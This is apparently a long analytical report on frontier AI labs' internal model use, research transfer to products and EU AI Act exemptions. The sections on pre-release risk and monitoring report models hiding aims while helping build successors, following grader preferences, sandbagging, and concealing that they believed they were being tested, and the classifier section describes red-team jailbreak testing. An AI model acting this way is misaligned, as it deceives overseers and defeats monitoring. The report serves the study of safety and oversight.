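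The secrecy made it harder for attackers to exploit the weaknesses, but it also left the public to guess whether the discoveries broke any algorithm or only weakened the assumptions behind it, because neither the companies nor the government said. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes online fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Anthropic had been more open about separate, theoretical findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum algorithms. It showed those results to outside cryptographers and the government, then published them for others to check.

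The models found weaknesses that had always existed, but an attacker would value knowing about them, and two companies had that knowledge before either released the model that found it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it. He adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed accounts of a requested pause. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes, however, that the agency didn't say whether it had made such a request.

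In these cases, network operators changed their plans because of models they could not use, which contradicts the containment assumption, at least if read literally. The known effects have been mostly beneficial because an early warning gives defenders time. In their statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### How much research the models do

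Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how much of it was automated.

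The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

The estimate depends on Claude's judgment of its own contribution, and a share of the work is different from a gain in speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). A larger gain would require Claude to speed up the tasks that people still lead.

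METR researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and they tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

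Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when those conclusions depended on redacted material.

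In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

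The two companies might differ, or they might be measuring different things. Writing more code doesn't speed up research if the researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. DeepMind's message has also changed. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one makes the October result less certain.

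### Can serious risk begin before release?

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that powerful models can endanger the public while they are still inside the company. Someone could steal a model, an employee could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions on its own. This makes models different from cars, for which testing before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the people who will use them. METR compares powerful models to research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strict security long before anyone has a product. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues focused on autonomous action and the possibility that a company could use its internal models to secretly accumulate great power.

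A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A company can end other risks by shutting down an API or telling staff to stop using the model, but METR points out that the stored weights remain a target. Delaney and colleagues reply that stealing an internal model's weights is probably no easier than stealing those of a model the company already offers to the public, and may be harder.

That is a good reply about the chance of theft, but a theft before release could still do more damage. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in March 2026 would have had it before Anthropic's partners could use it to find and patch flaws. METR's essay doesn't cite an actual theft. The LLaMA leak shows that a company can't get weights back once they spread, but the leak happened after Meta had started sending them to approved researchers.

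Misuse by employees is a concern mainly because they may have access to models without the usual safeguards. Their work sometimes requires such models. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial that measured how much it helped people with virology protocols, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Far fewer people have access to a model before release, and the company knows who they are and can log what they do. For everyday abuse such as fraud, this probably makes internal use much safer than a public launch. Limited access and logging are less reassuring when one determined person could cause a catastrophe with an unfiltered model.

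A model can do serious harm on its own initiative only if it pursues an aim its developers didn't intend, it is capable of acting on that aim, the company gives it enough access, and the people and programs watching it fail to stop it. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that hides its aims while it helps to build its successors, since it could influence what those successors learn. They acknowledge that their account of what internal models are allowed to do is speculative, because companies disclose so little.

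Some evidence suggests that a model's aims can go wrong. In a training run without safety training, o3 checkpoints increasingly followed their grader's preferences. Normally, only a developer's staff would have access to such a model. But following a grader's preferences is very different from plotting against the company. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cautions that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test won't necessarily do so in real use, although models have already occasionally behaved oddly outside tests.

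Companies can also monitor their models. At Anthropic, one system checks an agent's actions before they happen and can block them. It analyzed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家, or at least 21,000 that month. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority each week.

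This is much closer supervision than most software gets. But a blocked action may have been an honest mistake or a false alarm, and the figures don't include anything both systems missed. Monitoring also works better when a model's written reasoning accurately describes what it is doing. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic accidentally trained several models, including Mythos Preview, against their written reasoning, which could make that reasoning less trustworthy. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much this had affected Mythos Preview.

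The best argument for internal use is that it exposes faults while few people can be hurt. Anthropic learned how well Mythos Preview could hack before deciding who should have it, and chose partners who would use it for defense. OpenAI used an early version of Voice Engine to study safety and plan its safeguards. Stix and colleagues object that companies may discover a dangerous ability only after staff have started to rely on the model. In response to this kind of risk, METR proposes that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and secure the weights before training more powerful models. Companies can take both precautions and still learn from internal use.

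The release date is a poor guide to when precautions should begin. Mythos Preview could break into widely used software before it was announced, and the cryptographic discoveries were sensitive enough that two competitors withheld their methods. Both are examples of dangerous ability, which is weaker evidence than actual harm, and nobody has shown a catastrophe that began inside a company.

### What companies require before internal use

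Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting staff use it. The review included checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The review was shorter than the three weeks METR had for GPT-5, but it came before internal use, when it could still prevent harm inside the company.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed five AI developers for its safety index and found that their practices for internal use of models varied widely. One company had finished its external safety tests before broad internal use, another had finished only some of them, and a third had finished them afterwards. One had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release.

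In response, OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. The framework required extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached the "Critical" level of capability, or that OpenAI expected to reach it, even if OpenAI never released the model. OpenAI said it had no model at that level. This approach avoids burdening harmless experiments, but it depends on OpenAI correctly predicting how capable a model will be.

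In response to survey questions about everyday safeguards, two companies reported that they gave only staff with a legitimate research need access to helpful-only models, and only for a set time. One also had protections against misuse while the model was running, and the other kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. Neither selected the options for analyzing every interaction or for monitoring and correcting suspicious outputs in real time. Another company said its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm. All these answers are self-reported and don't establish how often staff follow the requirements.

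By the time of the institute's July 2026 index, Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover internal deployment. The institute still advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad access "rather than after". It also wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the company's safety advisory group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

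Laws in California and New York now require developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, but companies still largely decide which precautions are enough. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measurements such as the share of research that Claude leads.

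## How often and how quickly research reaches products

A fair estimate needs both the share of research that reaches practical use and the time that research takes to get there. RLHF, MuZero and LaMDA are famous largely because they, or systems built on them, reached practical use, so anyone who studied only such cases would conclude that nearly all research does.

Looking only at successes also distorts the estimated delay. Suppose researchers publish 100 techniques in 2023, and 10 reach products after two years and another 10 after eight. Someone counting in 2026 would find a 10% transfer rate and a two-year delay. Someone counting in 2031 would find a 20% rate and an average delay of five years. Recent examples therefore tend to look quick, because the slower techniques haven't reached products yet. The delays of under five years for RLHF and 13 months for MuZero's first flight may be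 unusually short.

### Counting patents

No public register records which papers went into which products, so researchers mostly count citations in patents. US inventors have to disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, including scientific papers. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, matched patents with 23,432 papers on human-computer interaction from 1980 to 2018. They compared the result with other areas of computing and with earlier studies of science as a whole:

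| Research | Share of papers that US patents cite |
|---|---|
| All science | About 1.5% |
| AI (two large conferences) | 5% |
| Biomedicine | 7.7% |
| Language processing (three conferences) | 11% |
| Human-computer interaction (four conferences) | 20.1% |
| Computer vision (three conferences) | 25% |

The AI figure covers the AAAI and IJCAI conferences but not NeurIPS or ICML, where much of the work on neural networks appeared. The data also end before language models became a major industry.

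On average, patents cited human-computer interaction papers that were 10.5 years old. This average includes later citations, so it can overstate how long an idea took to reach its first patent. If patents cite a 2005 paper in 2008 and again in 2020, the average lag is nine years, although the first patent came after three. Cao and colleagues also found that the typical lag grew from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. It may have grown partly because an older field has more old papers to cite.

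Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues analyzed more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents to find out how people use computer-vision research (*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, 2025). In a random subset of 100, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, according to a press release from Nature Asia. LatestLY reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The field also grew greatly over that period, so the increase doesn't show that a larger share of vision research led to surveillance. The study is better evidence about how people apply vision research than about how often they apply it.

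### Why a patent is a poor stand-in for a product

Companies patent many things they never sell. Medicine gives some idea of the gap between patents and products because clinical trials are also recorded. *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024) followed 43,091 British papers on dementia. Patents cited 7% of them, after an average of 4.3 years, while clinical trials cited 2%, after 6.6 years. Treatments in trials are still some way from being available to patients.

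A patent may cite a paper that the inventor never used, because patent examiners and attorneys also add references. When Cao and colleagues counted only citations in the body of the patent, which more often come from the inventors, the share of human-computer interaction papers cited by patents fell from 20.1% to 4.1%. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) similarly warns that a paper's citation of a patent doesn't by itself establish that anyone used the knowledge.

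Patent counts also miss many uses of research, because a company can build a published technique into its product without patenting anything. The Air Force, for example, could fly a modified MuZero without leaving a trace in a patent database. In AI, a patent citation is often not necessary for industry impact, although Cao and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient."

Research appears in public code sooner than in patents. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, identified 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability. About half had code on GitHub, typically within a year, while patents cited about 6%. The GitHub figure is inflated because the researchers drew part of their collection from a site that lists papers with public code, and a repository is a research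 artifact that may have no users. They put the delay for patents at more than eight years, which is best read as a minimum because they could follow even the oldest papers for only about eight.

Nobody has measured the share of AI research that reaches products. Most papers probably never do, but a prominent prototype is more likely to than an average paper. In Cao and colleagues' data, papers cited by patents had 117 academic citations on average, against 28 for the rest. Part of the difference may arise because inventors and attorneys find famous papers first.

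### Famous systems that never became products

OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days before retiring it, and never sold it. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, ranking above 99.8% of active players. It didn't become a product either.

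Parts of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did carry over to language models. OpenAI trained its Dota system with PPO, the algorithm it later used for InstructGPT. PPO existed before the Dota victory, but the project gave OpenAI experience running the algorithm at a very large scale. Jakub Pachocki, who led the research on OpenAI Five, went on to lead the development of GPT-4. Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, became one of the technical leads of Gemini. AlphaStar also learned by imitating people before it started RL. InstructGPT was trained in the same order, though this isn't evidence that one team copied the other.

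AI safety via debate has had less effect on products. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue about a question in front of a human judge, hoping that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. In their toy test with handwritten digits, a judge program that saw only six pixels of an image identified the digit 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them. Researchers have since run debates between language models, but no major assistant is known to have been trained this way. The closest technique in practical use may be CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to help its human trainers find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Like debate, it is meant to help people judge work they can't easily check, but it has no opposing debater.

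The three researchers who proposed debate had also worked on RLHF, so a lack of talent or connections can't explain why only RLHF was widely adopted. RLHF relied on people comparing two outputs, which they could already do in 2017. Debate needed models that could argue well and judges who could follow the arguments, and for most commercial tasks a simple comparison was good enough.

In these examples, the transfer rate depends heavily on what one counts. None of the three became a product itself, but the two game projects passed on experience and people to later products. A regulator counting prototypes would find no transfers, but might find two by counting techniques and know-how instead.

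### What changes the delay

The gap between research and use is likely to shrink when the same organization does the research and builds the product. Researchers at a company with its own AI assistant only have to convince another team to adopt their method, rather than find an outside adopter as a university must. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier.

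Often the same team does the research and builds the product. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023 and moved the staff of the Gemini app into the combined organization in 2024. When researchers and product staff work on one model, a training technique that improves it reaches every service built on that model at the next update. Nobody has to reimplement the technique, and the only natural place to check it is the review of the whole model.

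Tighter publication rules affect a laboratory's competitors more than the laboratory itself. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had begun vetting papers more strictly (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). The company also blocked some papers outright, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). A former researcher said it now "cares more about product" (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). DeepMind replied that under the rules researchers learned early on what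 they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to the blogger Joshua Berkowitz.

All these accounts come from one newspaper investigation, but the trend they describe is plausible. Anthropic's redactions in METR's 2026 assessment show a similar caution about helping competitors.

A publication embargo slows down outsiders who would copy the technique, and it also distorts measurements of how long research takes to reach products. If a laboratory invents a method in January, puts it into a product in April and publishes it in October, the delay from paper to product is minus six months, and a reviewer who waits for the paper sees the method only after it is in use. This already happens. Google was using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule long before DeepMind announced it.

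### A safety filter from prototype to production

Safety methods also reach products by these routes. One of the best-documented is the constitutional classifier, a filter that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. Language models then generate example requests and answers of both kinds, and the developers train classifiers to tell them apart. In the first design, one classifier checked the user's message and another scored Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, cutting it off if the score rose too high.

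In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that such a system "might not be practical to deploy".

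The team then gave the classifiers many more examples of harmless content, reset their thresholds and built them from a smaller model. Over the following year the costs came down a long way:

| Version | Refusals | Extra computing | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of all traffic | High | None found |
| Improved version, February 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% | One, in a public demo |
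| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | 0.05% of harmless queries | About 1% | None found |

The refusal figures are not quite comparable. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the rules in that test covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated that, with the prototype's broader rules, the improved method would wrongly refuse about 1.74% of traffic, which is still far below 44%.

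Anthropic put the classifiers into production with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), less than four months after announcing them. It moved quickly in large part because its own rules required stronger protection for any model that might give substantial help with such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but it expected to need the protection soon and wanted to practice. It accepted the first version's overhead and refusals, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) later acknowledged had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

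The newer version saves compute by checking in two stages. A lightweight test screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. If the second check adds 50% to the compute needed for an answer but only 2% of exchanges reach it, average compute rises by 1%. False alarms in the first stage are tolerable because a flagged user gets a second check instead of a refusal.

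Developers will sometimes use more computing power than that. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever customers have it use tools, and says this takes significant computing power.

### Interpretability tools become monitors

The first stage is a linear probe, which came out of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The probe is a simple formula applied to the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Claude computes these anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe and the external classifier each catch things the other misses.

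This transfer took about ten years if measured from the 2016 work on linear probes that Sharma and colleagues cite, or about one year if measured from Anthropic's first classifier paper.

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them down into parts people could understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Tools that translate activations into text were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, though the team didn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues had described a similar turn to practical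 problems at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how one such translator works. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which pushes the first copy to write informative descriptions. Training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

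Researchers had already used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The paper came out in May 2026, about three months after the model. Here too, practical use came before publication, although an audit tool that helps a few researchers doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as a monitor that runs on live traffic.

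### Do safety methods arrive later than capabilities?

The comparison by Septiandri and colleagues doesn't support their suggestion that responsible-AI papers transfer less often than other AI research. They compare these papers with figures of 16.9% for computer vision and 18.7% for language processing, which combine patents and repositories. By their own count, about half of the responsible-AI papers had repositories, more than either figure. Counting only patents, the share of responsible-AI papers is about 6%, close to the 5% that Cao and colleagues found for AI conferences and far below the 25% for vision. However, the two studies covered different years and selected papers differently.

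Individual cases vary widely in speed. Anthropic's classifiers took months to reach a product, while debate has not reached one after eight years. OpenAI had no sycophancy tests in its release process until GPT-4o failed in public, and it began adding them within days. Safety methods seem to reach products quickly when a company's rules or an embarrassing incident create demand for them, and when they don't make the product much slower or more annoying. Capabilities that customers will pay for rarely have to wait for a rule or an incident.

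Secrecy may bias the comparison further. If companies publish their safety work but keep commercially valuable techniques secret, outsiders will see safety methods reach products quickly and miss many of the capability techniques that reached them earlier. RLHF also complicates the comparison because it is both a safety method and a capability technique.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether safety or capability methods reach products sooner. A better study would list every safety and capability method that the main laboratories published in a given year, before anyone knew which would succeed, and check each year which ones were in use. The laboratories would have to disclose which methods their products use, or let an outside evaluator check.

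## Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act exempts some research and puts duties on what follows it, so developers who operate in the EU have to work with legal definitions rather than pick a convenient definition of "product". California and New York instead regulate the developers of the most powerful models, including some of what those developers do before release.

### What the AI Act exempts

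The Act has research exemptions in its articles, which are binding, and in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article.

| Provision | What it exempts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models, and their output, built and put into service only for scientific research | Any additional purpose ends the exemption |
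| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before market release or first use | Excludes testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping, which don't count as general-purpose models | Ends when the model is placed on the market |
| Recital 25 | Explains Articles 2(6) and 2(8), and separates scientific from product-oriented research | Other systems that researchers happen to use stay covered |
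| Recital 97 | A company's own general-purpose model, used purely for internal processes | The use must not be essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights |
| Recital 109 | People who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research | Looser than Article 2(6), which it can't override |

A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model.

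Article 2(6) depends on a system's purpose, while Article 2(8) depends on its stage of development. A biology laboratory that builds a model only to study proteins could rely on Article 2(6) as long as it uses the model. A company developing a commercial chatbot can rely only on Article 2(8), and only until the chatbot is released or put to use.

Under the Act, that period ends when a system is placed on the market or put into service. Placing on the market means first supplying the system in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, either to a deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority) or for the developer's own use in the EU, provided the use is the one the developer intended.

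Only systems can be put into service. A file of weights is a model, and adding a user interface generally turns it into a system. The Act can also apply to a foreign developer that doesn't put its system into service in the EU, if someone there uses the system's output.

The Act bans a few practices and puts heavy requirements on high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most other covered systems have light transparency duties or none.

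### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules for uses such as hiring and education now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the first standards came out only in October 2026.

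The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, though models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness reports. The original bans took effect in February 2025. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

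Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other violations. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures.

### A university posts weights online

Wernick and Meding argue that a university group can lose the exemption for a language model it trained by uploading the weights with its paper. Article 2(6) covers putting a model to use for research but doesn't mention making it available on the market, which is how they read a public download. Article 2(8) doesn't help either, because it only applies before a model reaches the market.

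They consider the objection that publishing models is a normal part of machine learning research, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom. They reply that the dictionary meaning of research is investigation, which a group can finish without uploading anything, and that the Act's exemptions already protect science. The second reply seems too quick, because EU courts interpret legislation in the light of the Charter, so a judge could decide that an exemption for science includes publishing the results. It is also unsettled whether a university's upload is a commercial activity.

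The answer matters less for most academic models than it may seem from the argument. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ computing operations in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.8 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of the guidelines' figure. The high-risk requirements apply to systems, so Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could avoid them by publishing the weights without an interface.

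The choice of licence can also backfire. A free and open-source licence removes some of the duties for a general-purpose model, unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning the possibility of large-scale harm. To protect itself, a university might restrict its model to scientific use, hoping to show that it never intended any other use. But a model with that restriction does not qualify as open source under the Act, so the university would lose the exemption from those duties.

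An open licence doesn't exempt high-risk or banned systems. The new ban on intimate images can apply to an image generator that wasn't designed to make them, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A group that posts an image generator with a working interface therefore has to think about safeguards now, whatever the courts decide about publication.

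### A company opens a demo to the public

The research exemptions almost certainly don't apply to a chatbot that a company releases to the public as a "research preview". The interface makes it a system, the company is acting in the course of business, and it doesn't matter that the chatbot is free. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that a public release probably can't have research as its sole purpose. Under Recital 97, releasing the chatbot also counts as placing its underlying model on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models begin at the same time.

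The label can still affect which duties apply. A system's category depends on its intended purpose, which the developer sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A notice saying that a general chatbot is not for hiring decisions might keep it out of the high-risk category. The same notice would be much less convincing on a page built to score CVs. A provider of a high-risk system also has to plan for foreseeable misuse.

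Limiting the demo to a few partners wouldn't necessarily restore the exemption, because supplying a system to even its first outside user can put it into service. The Act has no category for a limited preview, so to keep the exemption, a company would have to show that its partners were only testing the system and not yet relying on it.

### A model that only the developer's staff use

A model used only inside the company that developed it might still be stolen, misused or hard to control, so it matters whether the AI Act covers such models. Pistillo (2026) examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. He considers the question open but finds more support for including internal use than for excluding it.

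His simplest argument is about AI systems. "Putting into service" expressly includes supply for the developer's own use, and the definition of a system doesn't require outside users. If an American company gives its employees in Dublin an internal coding agent, it has arguably put a system into service in the EU. The company could also be covered as a deployer, because its staff there use the system. Even if the company keeps the agent in California, the law might still apply if the Dublin office uses the research it produces.

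The Act's coverage of general-purpose models is less clear, because it applies to them when they are placed on the market and doesn't mention putting them into service. To close this gap, Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a company's own model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff seldom work with bare weights, because a model needs tools, an interface and access to the company's computers to write software or run experiments, and together these make it a system.

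A company could respond by citing Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. An internal model that designs experiments for its successor seems to fit this exclusion. The dispute is over when a model reaches the market. Pistillo's reading is that this happens when employees start using the finished agent for their work, while the company's is that it happens only when outsiders get access.

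Recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes gives Pistillo some support, because it would be unnecessary if the Act never covered internal use. Companies might also be able to use the exemption to avoid the Act's obligations. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant obligations, and these are the models for which internal use matters most. Pistillo adds that excluding general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal tools but not its most capable ones.

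Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that a company places a system on the market whenever it uses the system in its own business. The Commission's guidelines lend this some support, since their examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include use for internal processes. But as he acknowledges, this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and nearly erases the difference between the two triggers.

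Even if he is right about scope, an internal coding agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so most of the duties would come through the model inside it. An internal tool that ranks job applicants would be different, because hiring is on the list. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect premises, examine records and order a company to give it access.

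### A pilot with real patients

Suppose a company tests an experimental diagnostic tool in a hospital, and doctors see its results while treating patients. The company hasn't sold the tool, but Article 2(8) doesn't exempt the pilot, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The company might argue that the pilot is scientific research under Article 2(6), but that would be difficult if it also wanted the results to support a later product.

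Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems in the real world before release if the national authority has approved their testing plan and, in most cases, the people involved have given informed consent. A test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Until July 2026 this route was open only to listed uses such as hiring and education. The amendment extended it to regulated products, including medical devices, without replacing the existing rules on clinical studies.

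It isn't clear how much Article 60 adds to a pilot running in December 2026, because the rules that classify medical AI as high-risk don't apply until August 2028. Until then, patients depend mainly on medical device law and ethics committees for protection. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* explains that most higher-risk devices containing AI will count as high-risk systems, but devices that a hospital makes for its own use will not. A hospital that builds its own tool could therefore run a pilot under different rules from a hospital that buys a similar one.

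Researchers and companies have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Developers need to know whether a study is exempt before the first patient takes part, and a court might not rule on the question until years later.

### Borrowing a distinction from chemicals law

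Much depends on what counts as scientific research, which the Act doesn't define. Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research, and Pistillo looks for the difference in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a substance further, trying it in a pilot plant and improving full-scale production.

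Pistillo draws two criteria from this, scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to deceive, so they can study deception under controlled conditions, would count as scientific. So would a model built to help people understand how networks work. Finding a better way to use the company's processors, or fixing weaknesses in its current models through RL, would be product-oriented.

Neither criterion transfers easily to AI. A limit in tonnes is a poor guide to danger when anyone can copy a file. Size is also a poor guide to whether work is research, since pure science can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider. EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly, with no size limit, and includes privately funded work and technological development.

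The purpose of a line of research can also change. Pistillo treats interpretability as typical of research that isn't aimed at products, yet Anthropic now uses linear probes, which came out of that field, to screen conversations with Claude. The early work on probes would still have been science at the time, but a company could honestly describe a project as scientific one year and use its results in a product the next.

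Chemicals law also requires companies to notify the EU's chemicals agency if they want the REACH exemption for product-oriented research. The agency can impose conditions, and the exemption initially lasts five years. The exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act requires no notice and has no time limit. A chemicals regulator can therefore find out who is working with a new substance before it goes on sale, while an AI regulator may not learn of a system until its release.

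### Opposite complaints about the same exemptions

Wernick and Meding worry that the exemptions are too narrow for academics. A university that had to meet the high-risk requirements would need risk management, documentation and cybersecurity measures for the life of the system, long after the doctoral student who built it had left. They concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first, but expect cautious legal departments to block publications anyway. They put the chance that the Act will influence research at more than 50%, judging by analogy with the EU's data protection law, whose effects on medical research took years to become clear. They report no case in which the Act has stopped a publication.

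Others worry that companies will use the exemptions to avoid stricter rules. Liane Colonna raised this concern in the title of a 2023 paper, asking whether the research exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage". A company could pay for a university project, let the university describe it as research, and build a product on the results. Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) found the exemption precarious and called for the EU to clarify it.

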